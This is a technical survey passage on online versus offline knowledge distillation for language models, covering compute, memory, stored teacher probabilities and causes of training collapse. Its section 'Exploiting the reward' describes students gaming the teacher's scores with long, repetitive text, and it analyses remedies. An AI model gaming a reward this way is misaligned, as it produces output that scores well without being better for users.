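For one pass through the data, the online method needs only 9% more arithmetic than the offline method. Over three passes it needs more than twice as much, but generation accounts for little of the difference. Of the 22.8 trillion extra operations, 19.2 trillion are for the teacher's scoring, because it scores three sets of responses instead of one.

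The table counts no operations for generating the offline responses because they came with an existing dataset. If the initial student has to generate them before training, the offline total for three passes rises only to 21.6 trillion operations. The table also leaves out DPO's reference model, which would add 1.2 trillion operations each time it scored a pair.

In a method such as DPKD, the teacher writes one of the two responses. That takes 4.8 trillion operations, compared with 0.6 trillion if the student writes it. But the teacher computes its own probabilities as it writes, so it doesn't have to score that response afterwards, and the total for one pass is 13.8 trillion. By this count, it is slightly cheaper to have the large model write the response than the small one. In practice it is much slower, because operations are a poor guide to how long generation takes. (Having a small model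 write the rejected responses is one way to keep generation cheap.)

### Why generation is slow

When a model scores a finished response, every token is already available, so the GPU reads the model's parameters from memory once and processes all the positions in parallel. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU has to read all the parameters again for every new token, and it does very little arithmetic each time.

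An Nvidia H100 GPU can, at best, read roughly 3 terabytes per second from memory and perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second. At two bytes per parameter, the 1-billion-parameter student occupies 2 gigabytes. At these speeds, reading the student from memory takes 0.67 milliseconds for each token, while the arithmetic takes 0.002 milliseconds. The student needs about 200 milliseconds to write its two 300-token responses in parallel. The teacher then scores both in about 10 milliseconds, and the student's update takes about 4 milliseconds. Generation therefore takes 94% of the time, although it accounts for only 8% of the arithmetic. If the teacher wrote a 300-token response, the GPU would have to read 16 gigabytes per token, and the response would take 1.6 seconds.

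Developers avoid much of this waste by generating many responses together, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. With 128 pairs in a batch, generating the 256 responses still takes about 0.2 seconds in this idealised calculation, while scoring and training take 1.7 seconds, so generation is only about a tenth of the total. Consistent with this, Kwon and colleagues, who worked with a student of this size, remark that methods with an extra round of rollouts need only slightly more computation than their own.

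Large batches work less well when responses are long. To avoid reprocessing earlier tokens at every step, the GPU stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, which it must read at every step. For Llama-3.2-1B, the cache takes about 33 kilobytes per token. A batch of 256 responses therefore needs 2.5 gigabytes at 300 tokens each, but 134 gigabytes at 16,000 tokens each, more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. Responses also finish at different times. If 255 of them end by token 300 and the last runs to token 3,000, the GPU spends the last 2,700 steps on a single response.

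This is why generation can take up most of the training time in reasoning experiments, where responses are long. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared ordinary on-policy distillation with a variant that uses three frozen models instead of one teacher. The three models had 16 billion parameters in total, four times as many as the single teacher, but the average training step took only 20% longer (1,043 seconds instead of 868). If scoring time grows in proportion to model size, scoring with the single teacher took about 58 of the 868 seconds.

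### Memory and idle hardware

A typical training setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. The 1-billion-parameter student therefore needs 16 gigabytes, and the frozen 8-billion-parameter teacher needs another 16. Online training has to keep both models available. The software that generates responses usually runs its own copy of the student, which needs the new weights after each update. In offline training, the teacher can score the whole dataset and then be removed from memory before the student starts training.

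If the stages run one after another on separate GPUs, each group of GPUs sits idle while the others work. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes a system for multimodal models that reduces this idle time by sending finished responses to the teacher while the student is still generating others. It keeps its several teachers in CPU memory and loads them onto the GPUs one at a time. Other systems generate responses with slightly outdated weights instead of waiting for the latest update, which keeps the hardware busy but makes the data less on-policy.

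Interruptions also make generation more expensive. DeepSeek's cluster can pause any job to make room for a more urgent one, and hardware often fails. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) points out that discarding unfinished responses and starting them again biases the training data toward short responses, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. The student would gradually learn to write shorter responses. DeepSeek's system instead records every token as soon as the model generates it, and resumes from the last recorded token.

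*SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute used by online and offline distillation for coding agents, which edit software and run commands over many steps. Its evaluation counts solved programming tasks, not preferences. In the offline version, the student attempts each task once before training, and the teacher scores those attempts once. The table shows GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter student with a 27-billion-parameter teacher, and for a 106-billion-parameter student with a larger teacher.

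| | 9B student | 106B student |
|---|---|---|
| Offline: generation | 176 | 368 |
| Offline: teacher scoring | 48 | 160 |
| Offline: student training | 192 | 240 |
| **Offline total** | **416** | **768** |
| **Online total** | **1,024** | **2,808** |

Generation with the 9-billion-parameter student took 3.7 times as many GPU-hours as scoring with the 27-billion-parameter teacher, although the rule of thumb would put scoring at three times the compute of generation. This may be partly because the GPUs wait while the agent runs commands and tests. Offline training also halved the peak number of GPUs in use, from 64 to 32, because the three stages could take turns on the same machines. The lower totals therefore reflect both less repeated work and less idle hardware.

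### Saving the teacher's probabilities

An offline method needs to score its responses only once, but it must store the results. A dataset of 7,000 pairs with 600 tokens each, about the size of the one Kwon and colleagues used, has 4.2 million token positions. A teacher with Llama 3's vocabulary produces about 128,000 probabilities at each position.

| Saved at each position | Bytes per position | Total for 7,000 pairs |
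|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the token in the response | 2 | 8.4 MB |
| The 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities | 300 | 1.3 GB |
| The teacher's last hidden state (4,096 numbers) | 8,192 | 34 GB |
| Probabilities for 128,000 tokens | 256,000 | 1.1 TB |

The table assumes two bytes for each number and four for each token's identifier. A terabyte fits on one ordinary drive, but the training software must reread all of it on every pass, and larger datasets quickly become impractical. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that full probabilities for a trillion tokens of pretraining text would occupy 128 petabytes. Kwon and colleagues save the 50 highest probabilities for each token.

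The third row shows DeepSeek's solution, using the dimensions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A language model's last step multiplies a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, by a large matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* describes saving only the teacher's hidden state and repeating this last step during training. This recovers the full distribution exactly but requires keeping the teacher's final matrix on the training hardware. The system sorts training examples by teacher so that it holds only one such matrix at a time.

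Keeping only the most likely tokens is simpler, but it changes what the student learns. Suppose the teacher gives token A a probability of 0.6, token B 0.2, and shares the remaining 0.2 among thousands of others. If we save only A and B and train with forward KL, we have thrown away a fifth of the probability, and the student will divide it between A and B. We can see this in the gradient. Write $S$ for the saved tokens and $z_a$ for the student's logit for a saved token $a$:

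$$\text{full: } \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a) - q(a) \qquad\qquad \text{truncated: } \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_a} = \Big(\sum_{b\in S} q(b)\Big)\,\pi(a) - q(a)$$

Truncating the teacher's distribution to tokens A and B and renormalizing it raises the student's target for A from 0.6 to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The target for B becomes 0.25, and the target for every other token becomes zero. The student becomes overconfident and doesn't learn which of the rarer tokens the teacher gave a reasonable probability.

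Anshumann and colleagues found that keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens can make distillation much less effective. They pretrained a 300-million-parameter student on web text with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and measured how well the student predicted the next token. With the top 12 tokens, it did worse than a student trained without a teacher. The top 50 gave only 5% of the improvement from the full distribution, and the top 300 gave 77%. Combining the missing tokens into one extra token raised the figure for the top 50 to 59%.

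The paper's own method saves a random sample of tokens, drawn according to the teacher's probabilities, so rare tokens are sometimes included and the saved probabilities are correct on average. An average of 12 different tokens per position was enough to match the full distribution, and training from these samples was 1.7 to 2.6 times faster than running the teacher alongside the student. In another test, which is closer to measuring preferences, an AI judge graded 3-billion-parameter students' answers to instructions. The average grade was 60.6 for students trained with the top 50 tokens, 62.2 with the full distribution and 65.6 with random samples.

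These problems may be milder in preference distillation, because models usually concentrate probability on fewer next tokens after alignment than in pretraining. In He and colleagues' coding experiments, the student's four most likely tokens accounted for 98.4% of the teacher's probability on average, and its top 128 for 99.97%. Increasing the list from 128 tokens to 1,024 gave no consistent benefit. But neither study trained on preference pairs. The rejected response in a pair may contain tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability, and a short list would have no scores for these tokens even though they matter. When a token is missing, He and colleagues' offline method uses the probability of the least likely token on the teacher's saved list of 1,024, which is the highest value the missing token could have had.

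### When the online method is the cheap one

Online distillation often has a reputation for needing little compute, despite the compute spent generating responses, because its advocates usually compare it with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs new responses, and it learns much less from each one because its score covers a whole response, while a teacher can score every token.

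The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation for an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on teachers' responses. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised the student's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition scored on correct answers, from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4%. The GPU-hours cover only the student's training and leave out the cost of the teacher.

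Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) also compares on-policy distillation with an offline method. The lab started with an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 solutions from a larger model. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating from its earlier runs, the lab estimated that reaching 70% offline would take about 2 million teacher-written solutions. By that estimate, on-policy distillation would need a ninth as many operations if the solutions already existed, or a thirtieth if the teacher had to write them. In GPU-hours, the ninefold saving would be closer to eighteenfold, because scoring takes less time than its operation count suggests. An online method can therefore use less compute than an offline one if it needs far fewer examples, though the offline figure here is a projection.

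In another experiment, the lab trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the trained model back into the original. Distillation reached the same performance in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Since it also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches, the lab put the total saving at 50 to 100 times. Reinforcement learning was still needed to produce the teacher, so the saving applies to each further student.

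In preference distillation, the usual alternative to an online method is DPO on a fixed dataset, which generates no responses during training. An online method may well use less compute than RLHF with PPO, but it uses more than DPO and has to produce a student good enough to justify the difference.

### What the laboratories do

Several laboratories now use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models. They train separate models for areas such as mathematics and coding, often with reinforcement learning, and then distil them all into one student. He and colleagues note that in industry the student is usually the same size as its teachers, so the purpose is to merge abilities rather than to make a smaller model.

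DeepSeek replaced a reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten teachers. It compares the student with the teacher over the whole vocabulary because comparing them only on the sampled token, though it saves resources, gives noisier updates and often makes training unstable. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a final stage with over 40 teachers. *Kimi K3* (2026) presents a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, and published notes on *Kimi K3* describe nine specialists followed by distillation from several teachers. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also has an on-policy distillation stage, according to Zhao and colleagues.

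Zhao and colleagues, working at Nvidia, also measured part of the compute this stage takes for the company's Nemotron-Cascade 2. They distilled Nvidia's mathematics specialist into the 30-billion-parameter model as it was before its distillation stage. A hundred steps took 301 H100 GPU-hours and raised accuracy on competition problems from 67.1% to 74.1%, close to the specialist's 74.4%. Nvidia's full stage also covers other domains.

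The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 250-billion-parameter model, calls a full-vocabulary signal from several teachers "trivial to write down and expensive to serve". *Motif 3* (2026) describes software that could compare full distributions, but training with its seven teachers used only the probability of the token that the student had chosen. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes open-source training software that requests only a small set of probabilities from the teacher, to avoid sending the rest between machines.

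### Generating only the beginning of a response

The student doesn't have to finish a response, because the teacher can score the tokens of a partial one. Reinforcement learning for mathematics, by contrast, needs a final answer to check. FastOPD trains on only the beginning of each response. Zhao and colleagues tested it with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for ordinary online distillation. The table gives H100 GPU-hours for 100 training steps. Its last column shows Relay-OPD, in which the teacher and the student take turns generating.

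| Student and teacher | Online, up to 16,000 tokens | FastOPD | Relay-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B from 4B | 56.8 | 11.7 | 173.3 |
| 4B from 30B | 199.1 | 77.3 | 604.4 |
| 14B from 235B | 480.0 | 169.8 | 1,546.5 |
| 30B from mathematics specialist | 301.4 | 147.5 | 933.5 |

FastOPD used between a fifth and a half as much compute as ordinary online distillation. It was also more accurate on competition mathematics, where the 4-billion-parameter student scored 52.5%, compared with 44.9% under ordinary online distillation. Generating all the responses once, before training, saved even more compute, using as little as 1/11.4 of the amount ordinary online distillation needed.

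Responses can be shortened only so far before training suffers. Zhao and colleagues ran a test with fixed responses from the initial student. They trained on only the first quarter of each response and used more responses to keep the total number of tokens the same. The student learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than with whole responses, probably because it never saw the later stages of a solution.

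Preference distillation has less to gain from limiting response length. Its responses are often a few hundred tokens long, so a 4,000-token limit would rarely shorten them. Ranking two responses with a judge, as in online AI feedback, also requires the complete responses. Shorter limits could still help methods that use the teacher's token probabilities.

### Letting the teacher and student take turns

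In speculative knowledge distillation, the student proposes tokens and the teacher replaces any it ranks low. The result stays close to what the student would write but avoids its worst mistakes. The teacher can check a block of proposed tokens in one pass, much as it scores a finished response. If it replaces a token, the student discards the rest of the block and continues from the replacement.

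Taking turns is faster than having the teacher write everything. On the idealised GPU from before, the 8-billion-parameter teacher needs 1.6 seconds to write 300 tokens. If the student proposes them in blocks of five and the teacher accepts them all, the student's writing takes 0.2 seconds and the teacher's 60 checks take 0.32, or 0.52 seconds in total. In ordinary online distillation, the student writes the whole response in 0.2 seconds and the teacher scores it in about 5 milliseconds. Taking turns therefore takes about two and a half times as long even in the best case, and each token the teacher replaces adds to the time.

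Relay-OPD, which also lets the teacher intervene during generation, cost about three times as much as ordinary online distillation for all four pairs in the table. Whether the better text justifies the extra cost seems to depend on the models. With the 1.7-billion-parameter student, Relay-OPD scored 32.7% on competition mathematics, ahead of FastOPD at 30.7%, speculative knowledge distillation at 28.2% and ordinary online distillation at 26.2%. With the 4-billion-parameter student, it scored 48.6%, 3.9 points below FastOPD, and cost nearly eight times as much as FastOPD.

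## Why does training on fresh responses become unstable?

Online training can cost more, and it can also fail outright. A student may improve steadily and then, within about 30 steps, start repeating itself until it hits the length limit on almost every prompt.

With a fixed dataset, a bad update leaves the data unchanged, so the next batch can correct the mistake. In online training, the damaged student writes the next batch. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, write the update for on-policy distillation in a form that makes this feedback visible:

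$$g \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big], \qquad A(s,a)=\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

$q$ is the teacher, $\pi$ is the student, and $d_\pi$ describes how often the student reaches each prefix $s$. The student's probabilities determine which prefixes appear, which tokens follow them and how those tokens score. Each update to the student changes all three, even though the teacher and the loss function stay the same.

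Almost all experiments on this kind of collapse train students on mathematics and count correct answers, so they don't measure preferences. The main exception is *PLaD*, which used summaries and dialogue to check its own labels.

### Extreme scores for single tokens

The form of on-policy distillation that takes the least compute scores only the token that the student sampled, using the log ratio $A$. This score has no lower limit. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the score is log(0.000001/0.2), or −12.2, which outweighs 120 tokens that score −0.1 each. The same token could score at most log(1/0.2), or 1.6, if the teacher gave it a probability of 1. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, point out that large positive scores are also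 rare, because the student mostly samples tokens it already gives a high probability.

The scores are correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the student has two options and gives one a probability of 0.8, while the teacher gives that same option a probability close to 1. The score is 0.2 when the student samples that option, which happens 80% of the time, and −12.2 when it samples the other. The average is −2.3, with a standard deviation of 5.0.

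An extreme score also affects the rest of the response, because all positions share the same parameters. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 token positions from one batch. The student's end-of-text token scored −22.5 and accounted for 32% of the influence that these positions had on one another. The chosen token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its score when an update used only one position, but did so only about half the time in full training batches.

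The noise would be worse still if developers used the exact gradient. An early token affects everything that follows, so the exact gradient of the reverse KL over whole responses multiplies each token's gradient by the sum of its own score and all later ones. The usual token-level version keeps only the token's own score:

$$\text{exact: } \sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{t'\ge t} A_{t'}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t) \qquad\qquad \text{token-level: } \sum_{t} A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

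Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, derive how the worst-case variance of each version grows with the response length $T$. If scores and gradients are bounded, the token-level sum grows at most in proportion to $T$, so its variance grows at most as $T^2$. The exact version combines up to $T$ scores with each of $T$ gradients, so its variance can grow as $T^4$. Doubling the length therefore raises the worst-case variance fourfold for the token-level version and sixteenfold for the exact one.

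Fu and colleagues also trained a tiny network of about 4,000 parameters to move a point along a line toward a target, and varied how much weight each step gave to later scores. With a high weight, the gradient variance in several runs stayed at least ten times higher than with a low one, and at full weight the point often drifted away from its target. These results favor the token-level version, although it doesn't penalize a token that starts a loop for the loop that follows.

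### Scoring more tokens at each position

Comparing the teacher and student over several tokens at each position reduces the noise. Fu and colleagues used the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. They distilled OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student's average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 28.2% before training, 36.4% after sampled-token distillation and 41.7% after distillation with the 32 tokens.

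Fu and colleagues also prevented the student from choosing very unlikely tokens when generating responses, which accounted for part of that gain. Without this restriction, training with the longer list scored 17.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, below the 20.4% of sampled-token distillation. With the restriction, the longer list scored 23.6% and sampled-token distillation scored 21.6%. Training collapsed quickly without the rescaling.

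*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage. Sampled-token distillation did about as well as comparing the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. The only clearly worse option was comparing just the single most likely token, because a small update can change which token that is. The two studies may disagree because they used different teachers. Li and colleagues' teacher was a version of the student after reinforcement learning, so the two models probably agreed on most tokens and produced few extreme scores.

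Reducing the noise doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues distilled a large teacher into a student from a different model family, and training failed in the same way even when they compared 100 tokens at each position.

### Clipping, trust regions and forward KL

Developers can also limit the extreme scores directly. Clipping raises any score below a threshold to that threshold, while masking drops tokens with such scores from the update. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several treatments with a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics teacher in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*. The table shows average accuracy on three competitions.

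| Treatment of extreme scores | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 41.27% |
| No treatment | 46.79% |
| Clipping | 47.86% |
| Masking | 47.72% |
| Forward KL in place of extreme scores | 49.00% |
| Trust region (TrOPD) | 49.85% |

TrOPD, Xing and colleagues' own method, keeps a token's ordinary score with probability $\min(q/\pi, 1)$ instead of applying a fixed threshold. If the teacher gives a token half the student's probability, the token keeps its score half the time, and the one-in-a-million token from the earlier example keeps it once in 200,000 times. When a token doesn't keep its score, TrOPD uses forward KL over the teacher's most likely tokens. It also trains the student to continue from openings that the teacher wrote.

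Forward KL helps because a low score tells the student to avoid a token without showing it what to write instead. Suppose the teacher gives token $v$ a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, with the remaining probability in both models on a single other token. The upward push on the student's logit for $v$ is

$$\text{reverse KL: } \pi(v)\big[A(v) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)\big] = 0.009 \qquad\qquad \text{forward KL: } q(v)-\pi(v) = 0.899$$

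The forward KL gradient is about a hundred times as large as the reverse KL gradient. The reverse KL figure is already an average over the whole vocabulary, so removing sampling noise wouldn't change it. Zhang and colleagues simulated a student that strongly disagreed with its teacher. Training took probability away from the student's top token, but that probability moved to other tokens, and the probability of the teacher's top token stayed near zero.

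Training can fail when it uses forward KL at every position. Xing and colleagues did this over only the teacher's most likely tokens, and accuracy fell to 1.40%. They attribute the drop to the bias from ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues' method uses forward KL only where the student assigns too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens. Compared with sampled-token distillation, it raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 points in code generation, but each training step took 2.5% to 6.8% longer.

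TrOPD also beat plain on-policy distillation by 5.11 points on instruction following. This is the closest of these results to preference training, though following instructions is only part of what people prefer in a response.

Two related proposals also use trust regions. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces the unbounded penalty with a smooth one that is bounded below. *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) changes the early responses rather than the loss, moving the student's token choices as close to the teacher's as a fixed KL limit allows. This method had the best average of those compared in two mathematics settings.

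### Scoring text that the teacher would not write

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores tokens that follow the student's text. As a response gets longer, it may become less like what the teacher would write, which makes the scores less useful.

Li and colleagues collected student solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. The gap may have narrowed partly because the study used only unusually long solutions, many of which had probably gone wrong early on.

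A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues trained the same student with limits of between 500 and 15,000 tokens per response. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best, while training collapsed late in the run at 10,000 and 15,000. In the 15,000-token run, the student's next-token probabilities first became erratic at the ends of responses, and the problem then spread toward the beginning. The teacher's probabilities showed a similar pattern.

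Long responses aren't always harmful. In *SimpleOPD*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) distilled a teacher for mathematical proofs. Once they had stabilized training by other means, they got better results with a limit of 32,000 tokens than with 6,000.

### When a stronger teacher does worse

We might expect a teacher with higher test scores to produce a better student. Li and colleagues found a clear counterexample with R1-Distill-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They tried two teachers:

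- JustRL-1.5B is the same model after further reinforcement learning. Distillation closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher.
- R1-Distill-7B is a larger model from the student's own family and scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. Distillation from it produced no improvement.

The overlap ratio, measured over the 16 most likely tokens, rose from about 72% to more than 91% with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, but hardly changed with the larger teacher.

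Li and colleagues then used JustRL-1.5B as the student. Distilling from R1-Distill-1.5B, the student's version before reinforcement learning, undid all the gains from that training. Distilling from R1-Distill-7B reduced the student's accuracy to about the same level, although this teacher scored higher than the student. The two teachers differ in size but come from the same training process, and distilling from either seems to move a student toward nearly the same behavior.

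Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must have learned something that the student's training did not cover. R1-Distill-7B was a much better teacher for R1-Distill-1.5B after further reinforcement learning.

They also conclude that the teacher and student must reason in similar ways. They compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers with similar test scores, using a 1.7-billion-parameter student that had only been pretrained. The teacher trained with reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model worked better, and its overlap with the student was higher at the start. The other teacher's overlap eventually reached the same level, but its student remained less accurate.

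The failing teacher's scores were still informative. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, R1-Distill-7B gave the correct one a higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's token-level scores conflict and partly cancel out, but they have not tested this.

Liu and colleagues studied a larger mismatch. Training was stable when they distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much stronger teacher from another family, gradients spiked and responses grew without limit after about 100 steps. They then used this teacher with a 7-billion-parameter student and compared several training methods on six mathematics tests.

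| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 19.0% |
| On-policy distillation with reverse KL | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions | 39.5% |
| Reinforcement learning and reverse KL (KDRL) | 41.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone (GRPO++) | 43.4% |
| Reinforcement learning and TGPO's guidance | 45.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions more than doubled the student's accuracy, so the teacher clearly had useful knowledge to transfer. On-policy distillation transferred little of it, and adding reverse KL to reinforcement learning gave a worse result than reinforcement learning without the teacher.

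Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization (TGPO) still trains the student on its own text, but also raises the probability the student gives to the teacher's most likely token at each position. The weight on this guidance falls to zero by step 200, after which training continues with reinforcement learning alone. Using the teacher's 5, 10 or 100 most likely tokens instead made no consistent difference. TGPO needs answers that software can check, and Liu and colleagues say its use for open-ended or subjective tasks remains unclear.

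### Responses that never end

Length makes the feedback loop stronger. Suppose 1% of a student's responses get stuck repeating text until they reach a limit of 8,000 tokens, while the rest average 500. The repetitive responses then make up 14% of all training tokens. If 5% of responses are repetitive, they make up 46%.

Luo and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in all three teacher-student pairs they tested on mathematics. Accuracy rose at first, and repetition was rare. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly every response hit the length limit. Between 30% and 60% of responses became highly repetitive, meaning their last 10,000 characters could be compressed to less than a tenth of their size. Accuracy on a separate set of problems fell at the same time.

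The teacher's scores don't prevent this, because repetition is easy to predict. If a sentence has already appeared ten times, an eleventh copy is a likely continuation for the teacher too. Luo and colleagues found that repeated tokens had higher advantages than other tokens throughout training. This had little effect while such tokens were rare. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of tokens, and their average advantage was 4 to 9 times that of the others.

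Luo and colleagues' remedy, Stable-OPD, penalizes moving away from a reference model and mixes complete, high-quality solutions into each batch. It improved average accuracy by 7.2% over ordinary on-policy distillation across six datasets and three models.

Some students stop ending their responses for a simpler reason. Models mark the end of a response with a special token, and the teacher and student may use different ones. Zhang and colleagues studied a pair with this mismatch, a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher:

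1. The student finishes a response with its own end token, to which the teacher gives almost no probability.
2. The very low score makes the student's end token less likely.
3. The student almost never chooses the teacher's end token, so it doesn't learn to use that one instead.
4. Responses get longer and start to repeat.

The overlap between the two models' likely tokens stayed high throughout, so it could not be used to detect the collapse. Zhang and colleagues call this "spurious agreement". When the teacher continued the student's text from around the point where repetition began, the teacher was also more likely to repeat itself. Giving both models the same end token prevented the collapse, as did masking the end token in the loss.

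Masking special tokens also helped in Fu and colleagues' experiments. It raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 40.7% under sampled-token distillation, but made almost no difference when they compared 32 tokens at each position.

Masking the tokens that end the reasoning and the response is not enough when the teacher's own responses are much longer than the student's limit. In experiments by He and colleagues, the teacher, SU-01, can reason for more than 100,000 tokens about a hard problem. Masking delayed the collapse, but the share of cut-off responses still rose sharply later. A KL penalty for moving away from the initial student reduced that share to almost zero. The table shows the scores of a student called Intern-S2-Preview on ProofBench, where an AI judge grades written proofs.

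| Training | ProofBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7 |
| Distillation with masked end tokens | 38.1 |
| Distillation with a penalty for leaving the initial student | 38.5 |
| Distillation with both | 44.5 |

These gains are relative to the untrained student, so they include the ordinary benefit of distillation. The score also depends on the penalty's strength. For another student, GLM-4.7-Flash, coefficients of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 gave scores of 37.2, 39.7 and 38.0. A weak penalty leaves training less stable, while a strong one limits how much the student learns from the teacher.

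### When the teacher's response always wins

PLaD and DPKD, which train on preference pairs, have a different problem. They assume that the teacher's response is better than the student's, which is less often true as the student improves. If the student catches up with the teacher, we should expect only about half of the preference labels to be right, and if it overtakes the teacher, most of them will be wrong.

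A modest rise in wrong labels makes learning much slower. In *PLaD*, 65% of the labels for summary pairs are right, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 30 percentage points. For its dialogue pairs, 54% are right, and the margin is only 8 points. It takes about 15 times as many dialogue pairs to distinguish the labels from coin flips with the same confidence.

An online method such as DPKD makes new pairs as the student improves, so more and more of their labels will be wrong. PLaD's labels don't get worse during a run because its pairs never change. Once the student matches the teacher, updates from fresh pairs cancel out on average, but individual batches still add noise.

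The labels also record only which model wrote a response, not why it might be better. If the teacher tends to write longer answers, the student can learn to reduce the loss by writing longer answers too. Asking a judge to compare the two responses, as online AI feedback does, avoids assuming that the teacher's is better but requires running the judge. *PLaD* measured its label errors only once, before training, so this account of how they change during an online run is a prediction.

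### Exploiting the reward

A student can also learn to get high scores without writing better responses. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an unrelated error, and that the two have equal variance. Among the highest-scoring responses, about half of the amount by which scores exceed the average will then come from the error. Training makes such responses more common, which is one reason RLHF uses a KL penalty.

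On-policy distillation has no separate reward model, but the teacher's probabilities play the same role. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that minimising reverse KL on the student's text is the same as maximising the teacher's log-probability plus the student's entropy:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log q(a\mid s)\big] + H(\pi)$$

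The first term acts as a reward, and a teacher may give high scores to text that it would almost never write itself.

Cui and colleagues compared a successful run, which used JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, with one that collapsed. The collapsed run used a Qwen3-4B teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student that had only been pretrained. The table shows the results on three years of AIME problems.

| Model in the collapsed run | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the limit | Highly repetitive responses |
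|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The loss fell as smoothly in this run as in the successful one, so the optimisation was working and the problem was the objective. Cui and colleagues had the teachers score responses the students generated before any training. In the successful setting, the highest-scoring responses were more often correct and tended to be shorter. In the other setting, they were almost never correct, and many were long and repetitive. Such responses were rare at first, but training made them common. Larger teachers with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

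When Cui and colleagues masked every response that reached the length limit, the student recovered from the collapse. Average accuracy over four competitions rose by 3.08 percentage points, although masking left only about 10% of responses to train on. The gain was 2.58 points with the 30-billion-parameter teacher but 0.51 points with the 8-billion-parameter one.

All these runs already included a penalty for moving away from the initial student model, but its coefficient was 0.001, whereas He et al. used 0.5 or 1.0. The setups differ in other ways, but such a small coefficient may have been too weak to prevent the collapse.

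Even when distillation succeeds, it seems to work mainly by making some of the student's existing responses more common. Before training, the student in Cui and colleagues' successful runs could solve 73 of the AIME problems when given up to 1,024 attempts at each. After training, it solved problems far more reliably on the first attempt, but none that it couldn't solve before. The student therefore needs to be able to produce good responses before training starts.

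### A supervised warm start

Developers can improve those first responses by fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text before online training begins. Li and colleagues did this with 200,000 teacher-written solutions. Compared with online training alone, the student's overlap with the teacher was much higher from the start, training was smoother, and final accuracy was better.

Cui and colleagues tested the resulting student in their own setup, and it never collapsed. It averaged 16.38% on the four competitions, 6.22 points more than the student without a warm start. Some of this gain comes from the fine-tuning itself, because the student was already more accurate when online training began.

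Zhang and colleagues' results let us separate the two effects. They fine-tuned students of three sizes, then trained them with ordinary sampled-token distillation. The distillation raised average accuracy from 20.1% to 20.9% for the smallest student, from 47.0% to 50.8% for the middle one and from 52.9% to 58.1% for the largest. Online training still helped after the warm start, but added little for the smallest student.

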